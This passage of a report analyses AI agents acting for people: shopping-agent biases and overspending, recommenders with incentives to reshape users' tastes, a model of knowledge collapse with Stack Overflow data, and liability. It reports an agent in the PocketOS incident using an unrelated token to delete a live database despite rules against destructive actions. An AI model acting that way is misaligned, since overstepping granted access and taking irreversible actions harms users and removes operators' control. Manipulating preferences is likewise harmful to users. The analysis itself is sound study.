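Here *U*ⱼ is a score that adds up the effects of the product's features, and the sum covers all eight products. For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge from the shop added 1.06 to the score, which multiplies the odds of selection by about 2.9. The badge would raise a product's chance of selection from 10% to about 24%. The table shows how three changes would affect a product that starts with a 10% chance.

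| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

Giving some weight to ratings and discounting advertising is reasonable, but the effect of position is harder to defend. Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the same product about five times as often in the middle of the top row as in the bottom right corner. GPT-4.1 strongly favored the first column. Neither telling the agents to ignore position nor replacing the web page with a plain text list made much difference. After Google updated Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model favored the top row instead of the bottom. An update like this could get Maria a different washing machine even though neither the shop nor her wishes had changed.

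The agents also made simple mistakes. When otherwise identical products differed slightly in price, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheapest about 9% of the time. Sellers could also exploit the agents' preferences. Allouah and colleagues had another AI rewrite one product's description without inventing any features. This had no clear effect in three-quarters of the tests, but in the rest it greatly increased the product's share of purchases, by 23.6 percentage points for one phone cover.

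The study found that agents have biases, but it had no human shoppers for comparison, so it does not show that agents choose worse than their users would. People also favour products at the top of a page and those with badges. An adviser running on the same model would probably recommend the same products for the same bad reasons, but Maria would have a chance to notice the cheaper machine if she looked.

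An agent can consider far more options than a person, but this helps only if it uses them. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with agents for restaurants and building contractors. A customer's gain from a purchase was

gain = value × fit − price

where fit was 1 if the purchase met every requirement and 0 otherwise. An agent that bought the wrong meal therefore left its customer worse off than if it had bought nothing.

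AI agents made worse purchases when they were given more search results. When Bansal and colleagues gave agents 100 results instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small share of the businesses, however many they found, so a customer would usually have been wrong to assume that the agent had compared all 100. The models also tended to accept the first proposal they received, which gave businesses a 10 to 30 times greater advantage for responding quickly than for offering better quality.

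Prices can also depend on whose agent is better. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models negotiate over electronics, vehicles and property. Against a strong selling agent, buyers with weaker agents paid about 1 to 2% more than buyers with an equally strong one. This would add less than £10 to the price of Maria's washing machine but several thousand pounds to that of a house. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, exceeded its user's budget in about 12% of cases.

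Agents with larger budgets bargained less, even though they were told to get the lowest possible price. Some revealed their budget when the seller asked, then paid more than the listed retail price. These models are old, and the stronger ones in the study didn't pay above retail. An adviser might suggest a poor opening offer, but Maria would know the shop's price and probably wouldn't agree to pay more.

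### Systems that gain by changing what people want

So far the user's wishes have stayed fixed, but a system can also improve its results by changing them, as with the social media recommenders described earlier. Chan and colleagues base this argument on work by Carroll and colleagues, Evans and Kasirzadeh, and Krueger and colleagues.

The incentive depends on how far ahead the system looks, as a simplified example shows. A video site can show a viewer varied videos, which he watches 60% of the time, or only true crime, which he watches 40% of the time. But after three weeks of true crime he develops a taste for it and watches 80% of the time. If the site offers one video a week, the expected number of views over *n* weeks, for *n* of at least three, is

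varied: 0.6*n*

true crime: 3 × 0.4 + 0.8(*n* − 3)

A system trained to maximize one week's views would show varied videos. One trained to maximize views over ten weeks would do better by changing the viewer's taste, which yields 6.8 expected views instead of 6. The two strategies yield the same expected views over six weeks. A system can learn to change the viewer's taste without any concept of manipulation, because training reinforces whatever raises total views.

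Looking further ahead gives an AI system a stronger incentive to shift users' interests, but it may not be necessary for such a shift. Chan and colleagues cite work by Krueger and colleagues suggesting that even a simple predictive algorithm may shift users' interests instead of getting better at predicting them, depending on how its developers train it.

Meta, YouTube and Spotify have all used recommenders trained with reinforcement learning, according to Chan and colleagues. But an incentive to change people's preferences doesn't show that a system has changed them, or by how much. Chan and colleagues say that measuring this in real products is an open problem, and they acknowledge conflicting evidence on many of the harms attributed to social media.

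Recommenders only advise, so this effect comes from the system's goal and how long the system pursues it. An agent that shops for someone over many years could have a similar incentive if its developer trained it on long-term satisfaction, because a customer with simple tastes is easier to satisfy. It would also have another way to shape those tastes, since Maria may come to prefer the brands it keeps buying. None of the experiments on shopping agents lasted long enough to test this.

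### Choosing what people see

People can only weigh options they know about. Marchal, Chan and colleagues argue in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) that AI systems increasingly determine what information reaches people, often in place of a search engine. They define an epistemic agent as a system that pursues goals such as finding or evaluating information without sustained human input, and that shapes the information available to others. They expect such agents to learn their users' tastes and routines, and perhaps to anticipate needs users haven't yet expressed.

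Such an agent would take over part of the first stage of a decision, which is noticing that there is something to decide. If it suggests a new washing machine when the warranty on her current one expires, Maria may start comparing machines without considering a repair. She might still choose the machine herself, but the agent would have framed the decision as a purchase. An agent that learns from her past choices could narrow her options further by leaving out kinds of products she has never bought.

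This is a forecast, and Marchal and colleagues also think that well-designed agents could improve human judgment. The shopping experiments give the forecast some support. Most agents in the simulated market contacted few of the businesses they found, and in the mock shop some brands of stapler never sold at all. Advice narrows choices too, since a chatbot that recommends three machines leaves out all the others. But someone who sees only three knows that the list is short and can ask for more, while someone who receives a finished purchase isn't reminded that there were other options.

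An adviser's list may also serve someone else's interests. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, a 2026 experiment, used a shopping chatbot to guide people towards an e-book, instructed some versions to persuade, and then asked participants whether they had noticed any bias. A seller can influence a choice this way even when the AI doesn't make the purchase.

### When delegating a choice makes sense

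Most people don't want to spend an evening comparing washing machines, and many would choose badly if they did. Shaw and Nave point out that cognitive surrender can be sensible when the system is better than the person. Their own results suggest that it doesn't need to be very reliable to help on average. If the chatbot gives correct answers to a share *q* of the puzzles, the expected accuracy of people with access to it is

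71.0*q* + 31.5(1 − *q*)

This exceeds the 45.8% that people achieved alone when *q* is above about 0.36. The calculation assumes that people would consult and follow the chatbot equally often however reliable it was, and that every mistake is equally serious. The puzzles trick most people, so the threshold would be higher for questions that people usually get right.

Agents can also find good options. In the market simulated by Bansal and colleagues, the leading models did better for customers than always buying from the cheapest business that offered the right items, because the agents could ask about other requirements. When the researchers gave the agents the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) cites evidence from real online shops that sellers' AI assistants increase sales and reduce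 returns. Fewer returns suggest that customers get products that suit them better, even though the assistant works for the seller.

People without expertise may have the most to gain. Someone who has never negotiated over a car could benefit from an agent that can judge prices well and spare them the embarrassment of asking for a discount. Marchal and colleagues also expect agents to give more people access to specialised knowledge. But these users are the least able to tell when an agent has chosen badly, and those who can afford only a weaker agent may be negotiating against a stronger one.

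Delegation works best when a person can say in advance what they want and can easily undo a mistake. Buying toilet paper meets both conditions, but buying a house meets neither, because buyers often learn what they want by visiting houses they end up rejecting, and the purchase is hard to undo. Clearer instructions sometimes help. When Allouah and colleagues told agents to prioritise price, the agents became much more sensitive to it and gave less weight to the shop's badge, though position still had some effect.

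For choices in between, an agent could search and then show its user a few options before it pays, including a good one it would have rejected. Maria would then see the quieter machine for £30 more. She might still approve the first item on the list without reading further, as many of Shaw and Nave's participants probably would have, but she could at least change her mind.

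## How individual reliance on AI could thin shared knowledge

Relying on AI can harm people other than the user. Much of what a community knows is a by-product of people solving their own problems. A developer who spends an afternoon tracking down a bug mainly wants her program to work. But she also learns how the software behaves, and if she posts her solution on a public forum, thousands of other people can use it. If an AI fixes the bug in a minute, her program works just as well, but she has nothing to pass on.

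In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) present a mathematical model of how individual reliance on AI could thin shared knowledge. In the model, accurate AI helps everyone who uses it today but can leave later generations worse off. Under some conditions, the community's general knowledge eventually falls to zero, which they call knowledge collapse. The work is purely theoretical, so it can show how a collapse might happen but not whether one is under way.

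### One effort, two kinds of knowledge

The model separates general knowledge, which is useful to a whole community, from context-specific knowledge, which concerns one person's case. For the developer, how a programming library works is general knowledge, and what went wrong in her program is context-specific. People often learn both at once, as she did while fixing the bug.

Each person in the model lives for one period and makes two guesses, one about a general fact that is the same for everyone and one about her own case. A guess counts as right if it falls within one unit of the truth. The model measures knowledge as precision, which is one divided by the variance of the remaining error. With precision τ, the chance of a right guess is

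S(τ) = 2Φ(√τ) − 1

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A precision of 1 gives a 68% chance and a precision of 4 gives 95%, so each extra unit helps less than the one before.

Her precision about the general fact is *X*, the stock of public knowledge that she inherits from earlier generations. Her precision about her own case is

Y = σ⁻² + λI·e + τA

Here σ⁻² is what she would know without trying, *e* is her effort, λI is how much a unit of effort teaches her about her own case, and τA is the precision of the AI's recommendation. Her expected payoff, compared with getting both guesses wrong, is

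U = ΔG·S(X) + ΔX·S(X)·S(Y) − e^α/α

ΔG is the value of getting the general fact right, and ΔX is the extra value of also getting her own case right. The two add up to 1. The last term is the cost of effort, and α, which is greater than 1, sets how steeply that cost rises. The formula gives no value to getting only her own case right, because Acemoglu and colleagues assume that this would be worthless, as when a doctor observes every symptom but doesn't understand the disease.

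She increases her effort until a little more would cost as much as it gains her:

ΔX·S(X)·λI·s(Y) = e^(α−1)

The left side is the gain from a little more effort. The term s(Y) is the slope of S at Y, meaning how much a little more precision would improve her chances. The right side is the burden of that extra effort. She tries harder when the stock of general knowledge is larger, because understanding her own case is then worth more. A more accurate AI reduces her effort, because she already knows most of what she would have learned on her own.

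Her effort also adds slightly to what everyone knows. The stock of general knowledge changes from one period to the next according to

X(t+1) = [Σ² + 1/(X(t) + λG·I·e)]⁻¹

X(t) is the current stock, *I* is the number of people who pool what they learn, *e* is the effort each of them makes, and λG is how much general knowledge a unit of effort produces. The sum X(t) + λG·I·e is the current stock plus the general knowledge people produced this period. Σ² measures how quickly general facts change, for instance when programmers rewrite a library or a new disease appears. These changes make part of the stock out of date. One person's contribution to the stock is too small to affect her own payoff, so she ignores it when deciding how much effort to make.

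### Better advice, then worse decisions

Suppose that α is 1.5 and that ΔX, λI, σ⁻² and X all equal 1. Without AI, the equation for effort gives *e* ≈ 0.026, and the person gets her own case right about 69% of the time. If an AI gives her a recommendation with a precision of 3, her effort falls to about 0.0003 and she gets her own case right about 95% of the time. Her chance of getting both guesses right rises from 47% to 65%, so it makes sense for her to rely on the AI.

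This calculation holds general knowledge fixed, but almost nobody is now replenishing it. Suppose Σ² is 0.5 and λG·I is set (at about 38.6) so that people's effort before AI was exactly enough to keep X at 1.

| Generation | General knowledge (X) | General fact right | Own case right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last before AI | 1.00 | 68% | 69% | 47% |
| First with AI | 1.00 | 68% | 95% | 65% |
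| Second | 0.67 | 59% | 95% | 56% |
| Third | 0.51 | 52% | 95% | 50% |
| Fourth | 0.41 | 48% | 95% | 46% |
| Long run | 0.03 | 15% | 95% | 14% |

The first three generations do better than people did before AI, and the fourth does slightly worse. The AI's advice stays equally good, but each generation understands less of what it needs to use that advice. These numbers are hypothetical, and the decline would be slower if general facts changed more slowly. But they show why a study of the first generation, the only kind possible today, could find only benefits.

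### When the decline becomes a trap

In this illustration, general knowledge shrinks to almost nothing but never reaches zero. Zero can become a trap, towards which a community slides once its knowledge is low enough, but only if people's effort responds very strongly to its rewards. Economists measure this response as an elasticity, here the percentage change in effort when the reward for effort changes by 1%. In the model, the elasticity equals 1/(α − 1), and it must exceed 4 for a trap to exist.

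The number 4 comes from comparing two rates of decline. When X is very small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X², so halving X cuts the required effort to a quarter. The effort people actually make is proportional to X raised to the power 1/(2(α − 1)). At α = 1.5, the elasticity is 2 and this power is 1, so halving X only halves people's effort, which is more than required, and knowledge recovers. At α = 1.2, the elasticity is 5 and the power is 2.5, so halving X cuts effort to about 18%, which is too little, and knowledge keeps shrinking.

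An elasticity above 4 means people's effort responds strongly to its reward. If the reward fell by 10%, people with an elasticity of 5 would cut their effort by about 41%, compared with 19% at an elasticity of 2.

When effort is this elastic, the outcome also depends on how accurate the AI is. Acemoglu and colleagues identify a level of accuracy they call the complete-collapse threshold. Below it, a community's knowledge settles at either a high level or zero, depending on whether it starts above or below a tipping point. As the AI becomes more accurate, the high level falls and the tipping point rises until they meet at the threshold. Above the threshold, knowledge falls to zero wherever it starts. A small improvement in AI could therefore cause a large loss of knowledge in the long run.

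Larger communities can tolerate only slightly more accurate AI than smaller ones can. When α is 1.2 and the community is already very large, having ten times as many people pool their knowledge raises the threshold by about 0.9 units of precision.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, complain that social media posts presented this conditional result as proof that AI must destroy human knowledge. The equations don't prove that, but they show that the outcome can be poor even without a trap. In the illustration above, where α = 1.5 rules out a trap, people still end up getting both guesses right only 14% of the time.

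### The most accurate AI is not the best

If more accurate AI advice helps people now but reduces their general knowledge later, some level of accuracy should give the best long-run result. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, provided people start with a modest amount of information about their own case, long-run welfare rises with the AI's precision up to a single best value and then falls. This holds whether or not collapse can be a trap. In some cases the best value is zero, so any AI advice lowers long-run welfare. In the illustration, the best value is about 0.1, far below the AI's precision of 3, and even at 0.1 people end up only marginally better off than without AI.

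When a community can get stuck in collapse, the best precision approaches 1/α of the complete-collapse threshold as the community grows very large. At α = 1.2, that is about 83% of the threshold, so the ideal policy keeps precision somewhat below it.

Acemoglu and colleagues then propose a two-phase policy for a regulator, which could lower the precision of the AI's recommendations by adding random noise. The regulator first suppresses the recommendations completely, so that people have to learn for themselves and the stock of general knowledge recovers past the tipping point. It then allows recommendations again but permanently caps their precision at the best value. A community with plenty of general knowledge could skip the first phase, while one whose general knowledge had already fallen too far could not recover even under a complete ban.

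The calculation ranks each policy by its average welfare over an unlimited future, so any finite pause appears harmless, however long it lasts. But patients would receive worse diagnoses during a pause in medical AI, and a regulator would have to weigh that harm against a collapse that may never come. The calculation shows where a community should end up, but it doesn't show that getting there is worth the harm done along the way.

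### The "agentic AI" in the model only gives advice

Acemoglu and colleagues call the technology in their model "agentic AI", and their introduction mentions future systems that might carry out trades for an investor. But in the equations, the AI only sends a recommendation. The person combines it with what she already knows and makes both guesses herself. The AI therefore lacks directness of impact, one of the four properties that Chan and colleagues use to describe agency, and the model does not represent a long series of dependent decisions. By this report's definitions, the model describes an advisory tool, and it implies that advice alone could cause a collapse.

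An agent that acts instead of advising could reduce effort further. Someone who receives a recommendation still has to understand enough to use it, and in the model this is the only reason general knowledge affects how hard she tries. If an agent fixes the program for her, she needs neither kind of knowledge, and her reward for learning disappears. In the illustration this would make little difference at first, because advice had already reduced her effort by about 99%. It would matter more where advice is less accurate and people still do much of the thinking, or where they learn by carrying out the advice, as programmers do from the debugging that agents take over.

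One of the model's main assumptions is that the developer needs general knowledge to interpret the AI's advice, so losing that knowledge hurts her. Autonomous action also weakens this assumption, because an agent could supply the general knowledge itself and complete the task even if she understood nothing. People might then keep getting good results for a long time while their own knowledge disappeared. The loss would hurt them less in everyday life, but they would also have less warning of it and would find it hard to judge the agent's work.

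Agents could also help. An agent that tries three fixes in a live system finds out which one works, while a chatbot finds out only if the user reports back. Each job could add to general knowledge without any human effort if the operator published what the agent learned, but it would add nothing if the operator kept the results private. Either effect could be larger, and the model can't show which, because its AI neither acts nor learns from the outcome.

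### Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

The clearest sign that people are sharing less comes from Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers ask and answer questions. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), cited by Kallel and El Louadi, found that activity there fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, relative to comparable platforms and to regions with restricted access to ChatGPT. The fall since then has been far larger, according to monthly counts from the site's public database in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026).

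| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (release of ChatGPT) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The number of questions had already nearly halved from its peak by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, but the average rate of decline then rose from about 0.6% a month to nearly 10% a month. The database leaves out deleted questions, and Cornelißen points out that older months have had more time for deletions, so the true fall is probably steeper.

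Help-seeking has not declined on every site. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared 26 Reddit communities that give practical advice, on subjects such as law and personal finance, with 90 hobby communities. They estimate that posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby ones, and their results rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. They also found too few AI-written posts to hide a decline in human posts, even one as small as the smallest that earlier research had reported for Reddit.

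Ibrahim and Zaki then ran the same analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. It produced apparent effects as large as those in the published studies, because different kinds of community were already growing and shrinking at different rates. Some of the early 25% fall on Stack Overflow may therefore reflect trends unrelated to AI. Such trends are much less likely to explain a fall of 99% in under four years. The Reddit result is also limited, because the main comparison ends in May 2023, when AI was less capable and fewer people used it. It is still good evidence that people don't stop asking each other for help as soon as a chatbot is available.

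A drop in questions doesn't necessarily mean that knowledge is being lost, because many questions repeat old ones. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, examined which kinds of questions disappeared. Basic questions fell from about a third of all questions before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years later, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%. The loss of basic questions was concentrated in topics that the site already covered heavily, and a community loses little when people stop asking questions it has answered many times.

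However, these are shares of a shrinking total. Han and colleagues sampled questions about the programming language Python, but if the same shares held across the site, the number of advanced questions fell from about 16,000 a month to about 2,200. Most of the hard questions seem to have disappeared too, though AI may have removed the easy ones first.

According to Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company's senior vice president of community argues that critics mistake a change in how people reach knowledge for the disappearance of that knowledge. The company has an obvious interest in this view, but it is right that the old answers still exist and that developers now reach many of them through AI. The argument is weaker for new knowledge, because the old answers don't cover next year's software libraries and someone still has to work out how those behave.

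Kallel and El Louadi suggest that the discussion may have moved to places researchers can't see, such as private chats with AI, companies' internal pages and developers' training data. If so, people may be reasoning as much as before, but in private. This could be almost as bad for the wider community, since a solution in a private chat helps only the user and perhaps the company that runs the AI. If the company trains its next model on such chats, the knowledge could reach the public again, but through a product the company controls instead of a page anyone can read and correct.

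The evidence from Wikipedia is thinner. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research by Lyu and others, including Acemoglu and Ozdaglar themselves, which found that people read and wrote fewer articles on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute for the encyclopedia. This fits the model, but Ibrahim and Zaki describe the effects on contributions as bounded, and nothing comparable to Stack Overflow's fall has been reported there. <br>

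### Would people really stop learning?

The prediction of collapse depends on how strongly people's effort responds to AI, which Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate. Kallel and El Louadi point out this gap. They expect the response to vary widely, because doctors, lawyers and engineers have licences, reputations and legal liability to protect, and can't stop learning just because an AI gives good answers.

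*Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from the MIT Stone Center, which published the model, accepts much of this. It explains that where learning is "sticky", as in professions with mandatory training, AI erodes collective knowledge but doesn't eliminate it. Collapse is therefore more plausible in fields where people learn only when they need an answer, which is how many people used Stack Overflow. Licensing may not be a complete defence, though, because the doctors whose detection of bowel growths declined after their clinics introduced AI were still licensed and treating patients.

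People may also use the time AI saves them to learn something else. A developer who uses AI to fix routine bugs might spend that time on a harder problem and publish what she finds. Kallel and El Louadi argue that if people regularly did this, the central mechanism would fail. Advanced questions on Stack Overflow should then have become more common. They appear to have become much rarer, although developers could be publishing their harder work elsewhere.

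Kallel and El Louadi propose to measure how adopting AI changes public contributions, such as documentation and shared code, by following teams or firms that adopt it at different times. They would separate people who contribute less from people who stop contributing, since they expect the second group to matter more for a collapse of shared knowledge. Even a good study would capture only the first few years, and habits and professional rules could change a great deal after that.

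Kallel and El Louadi add a historical reason for doubt, which is the long record of similar warnings that proved to be false alarms. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful, and later critics made similar predictions about printing and the internet. But Kallel and El Louadi concede that earlier tools mostly stored or transmitted the results of human reasoning, whereas AI can do some of the reasoning itself. The precedents are a weak guide if that difference matters, and in the model it is the only reason effort falls.

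### Older experts

Everyone in the model is alike, lives for a single period and learns only for private benefit. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that real generations overlap. Robbins cites anthropological research suggesting that humans evolved long lives partly because grandmothers helped provide for children and pass on what they knew. Senior doctors, engineers and teachers play a similar role today. They maintain general knowledge because their students and reputations depend on it, so they still have a reason to maintain it when an AI gives beginners good advice.

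In the equations, these experts would add a fixed amount to general knowledge in every period, however little effort beginners made. X would then have a floor above zero, so it could not collapse completely. This is a good objection to the most dramatic result, but it is weaker against the milder one, since a small contribution from experts would sustain only a small stock of knowledge.

Maintaining a minimum level of shared knowledge also requires new experts. Today's experts learned by doing the kind of work that beginners now give to AI, so a generation that skips this work might produce fewer experts to replace them. Robbins treats the older group as a demographic fact, but age alone doesn't guarantee that its members will have the knowledge that matters here.

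Evidence on whether experts keep contributing is mixed. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) summarises research in which the decline was concentrated among newer users, while experienced contributors remained active. But a later study by Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors over 17 months and found that those with high reputations withdrew at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). Experts may have stayed at first and left once there were fewer people to help. If they are now leaving, Robbins's floor is less secure, at least in public forums.

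*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) models an AI that gets worse as more people use it, because it has less human work to learn from. Everyone ends up relying on AI if this effect is weak, but if it is strong and the task is rewarding enough, some people go back to doing the work themselves while others keep using AI. Acemoglu and colleagues instead hold the AI's accuracy constant, even as human knowledge vanishes. A decline in accuracy could push people back towards learning, though it would also make the AI's advice less useful in the meantime.

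*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues in which people can learn for themselves or copy from an AI that learns from them. Easy copying made the population better off overall only if people could learn for themselves after a copied answer failed. This safeguard requires people to notice the failure. They will notice if a fix they copied produces an error message, but may not if an agent keeps patching its own mistakes.

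### When AI produces general knowledge

The main version of the model assumes that only people create general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi consider this its most vulnerable assumption. They point to AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures and whose results biologists everywhere can use. They also argue that AI could make human effort more productive, for example by helping a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report. This would raise λG in the law of motion, so less effort might still produce as much shared knowledge.

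Acemoglu and colleagues examine both possibilities in extensions to the model. In one, a more accurate AI also gets better at pooling what people learn. The number of people who effectively share knowledge becomes

I(τA) = I₀ + exp(η·τA)

where I₀ is the number without AI and η sets how fast AI improves pooling. They prove that general knowledge still shrinks towards zero as AI becomes extremely accurate if η is less than 1/(2(α − 1)). At α = 1.5 this limit is 1, which means that every additional unit of precision would have to multiply the AI's contribution to pooling by about 2.7 to escape the result. At α = 1.2 it would have to multiply it by about 12. Better pooling helps, but it is unlikely to keep up at that rate indefinitely, because a community has only so much human learning to pool.

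In the other extension, AI creates general knowledge without human effort. The law of motion gains a term, τsyn, for what the AI adds in each period:

X(t+1) = [Σ² + 1/(X(t) + λG·I·e + τsyn)]⁻¹

General knowledge can then no longer settle at zero. Effort and general knowledge still fall as AI advice becomes more accurate, so Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that their main results hold as long as AI can't fully replace human contributions.

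That conclusion is correct about the direction of the effect but understates how much even a modest contribution from AI could change the outcome. In the earlier illustration, people's effort before AI added 1 unit of precision to general knowledge in each period. If AI added half a unit, the long-run chance of getting both guesses right would be about 60%, compared with 47% before AI. Later generations would do as well as people did before AI if AI added only about 0.12 units. The main version of the model assumes that AI adds nothing, and under that assumption the illustration shows a severe loss.

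AI clearly adds to general knowledge in some fields. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that it can produce real novelty where a program can check the answer, such as in formal proofs, and they cite an AI that discovered faster ways to multiply matrices. In 2026, AI systems proved mathematical results that had been open for decades. A model in which only people produce general knowledge is therefore out of date for mathematics.

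It's less clear how far this extends. Proof checkers can't determine whether a treatment works or why a company's software fails under heavy use, and in such fields AI trained on its own unchecked output may repeat its mistakes. A proof can also be correct and public without many people understanding it. In the model, X is knowledge that people can apply to their own cases, so a theorem that only machines can follow would add to X only if an AI or a mathematician explained it well enough for others to use.

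### Pooling knowledge instead of capping accuracy

These doubts weaken the case for capping AI's accuracy. A regulator would need to know how readily people change their effort and how much general knowledge AI adds, and an error in either estimate could make the cap harmful. Kallel and El Louadi also consider a cap politically unworkable, because no company wants to degrade its own product, a rule would have to define accuracy's many dimensions, and countries would need to check on one another. They see more hope in rules for particular professions or in warnings like those on medicines.

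The model also supports a remedy with fewer drawbacks, which is to increase the number of people who pool what they learn. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this always raises long-run welfare when a high level of knowledge can be sustained. Each person's effort becomes more useful to others, and the larger stock of knowledge then encourages everyone to learn more. Kallel and El Louadi accordingly recommend support for open repositories, professional bodies and universities that check and preserve knowledge. A single country or profession could do this without an international agreement.

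Shared knowledge may be difficult to fund. In *Discussion of "AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse" and the geopolitical backdrop*, Fetzer argues that the present economy rewards private prediction much more than public checking and explanation. A company can charge for a recommendation that fits one customer, but it has trouble charging for knowledge that everyone can use. Fetzer therefore wants public and community institutions to reward people for verifying claims as well as for producing new ones.

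One large AI system might pool knowledge less well than several specialised ones. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models an AI that learns from people's beliefs and feeds the result back to them. If the AI updates too quickly, no weighting of its training data reliably improves learning across a broad range of situations. Systems trained on local or topic-specific data reliably improve learning, and replacing several of them with a single global system leaves people worse informed about at least one subject. By this reasoning, programmers, doctors and lawyers would each do better with a specialised system that draws on their own community's work than with a general chatbot they all share.

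## Who is responsible when an agent acts

When an agent deletes a database or pays the wrong account, the people it harms will want to know who has to put things right. This differs from a community's gradual loss of knowledge, for which no single person is to blame.

When an AI system only gives advice, the person who acts on it is usually the first to answer for the result. If the employee planning her trip to Lisbon books a bad flight on a chatbot's suggestion, her manager will ask her about it, because she saw the options and paid. But the system's owner can also be held responsible. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after flying to his grandmother's funeral. The airline refused to pay and argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this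 argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) recounts. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a German ruling that made Google liable for its AI search summaries, even though users could have checked them.

Companies can be responsible for advice as well as actions. Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent acts, because its user may not have chosen the harmful act or known about it until afterwards.

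### One deletion, four companies

Four companies had a part in the incident in April 2026 when an AI agent deleted PocketOS's live database. PocketOS gave the agent its task, Cursor made the agent, Anthropic supplied the model and Railway stored the data. PocketOS was both the user and the deploying organisation, because it used the agent on its own systems.

Two of the companies have published accounts. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, explains that the agent found the token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

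| Company | What it knew | What it controlled | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS (user and deployer) | That agents can be destructive, since it had written rules against it, but not, according to Crane, that this token could delete data | Which files the agent could read, and where it kept copies of its data | Kept the token out of the agent's reach, and kept a recent backup elsewhere |
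| Cursor (developer of the agent) | That its safeguards had failed before, including a bug that one of its staff acknowledged in December 2025 | The agent's standing instructions, and when it had to ask for approval | Enforced an approval step before destructive commands |
| Anthropic (developer of the model) | Nothing about PocketOS's systems, as far as either account shows | How it trained the model | Trained the model to check more carefully before deleting, with no guarantee of success |
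| Railway (tool provider) | That its API deleted storage immediately, while its dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo the same action | What each token could do, and whether a deletion was final | Added a delay or confirmation, or made narrow tokens the easy choice |

Crane writes that every Railway token in effect gave full control. Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed, but concedes that the process didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest route gave more access than the work needed. Both agree that the token involved was too powerful and that a single call could delete live data with no way to undo it. These points of agreement are the most useful parts of their accounts, because each man has a reason to blame someone else.

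Railway probably had the easiest way to prevent the loss. It already offered an undo period on its dashboard and extended it to the API soon after the incident. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also recovered all the data, though by then Crane had restored a three-month-old copy. But PocketOS or Cursor could also have prevented the deletion, and Railway's mistake doesn't excuse theirs.

The car-rental businesses that used PocketOS's software knew nothing about the agent and controlled none of this. Some had customers arriving to collect cars but no record of who those customers were. The businesses would naturally complain to PocketOS, which could then try to recover its losses from its suppliers. Crane wrote that he had contacted lawyers.

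In other cases the user and the deployer are different people. In *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, Brinsa (2026) imagines an employee who asks an agent to help with a customer's complaint, wanting only a draft reply. Her company has connected the agent to customer records and outgoing email, and the developer has set it to send messages without confirmation. If the agent emails private information to the customer, the company's and the developer's choices turned her harmless request into a leak.

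### The responsibility gap

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) summarises a 2004 argument by the philosopher Andreas Matthias that nobody is responsible for what some machines do. Manufacturers are normally responsible for defects in their products. But a machine that learns can behave in ways its manufacturer couldn't foresee or control, which makes it hard to hold the manufacturer responsible. Society must then either ban such machines or accept a responsibility gap, in which no one is responsible for the harm they cause.

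Krook argues that an agent's developer can't predict what it will do for each user, and the user can't predict how it will carry out a prompt. The agent can't be held legally responsible either, because it has no legal personhood. Krook also raises the problem of "many hands" from business ethics, in which so many people contribute to a bad outcome that no individual is clearly responsible.

Much depends on how much detail someone must foresee about a harm to be responsible for it. Probably nobody at PocketOS or Cursor expected the agent to try to fix a credential problem by deleting storage. But both companies had written rules against destructive actions, which suggests that they foresaw this kind of harm. If foreseeing the kind of harm is enough, the deletion is a case of "many hands" rather than a true responsibility gap.

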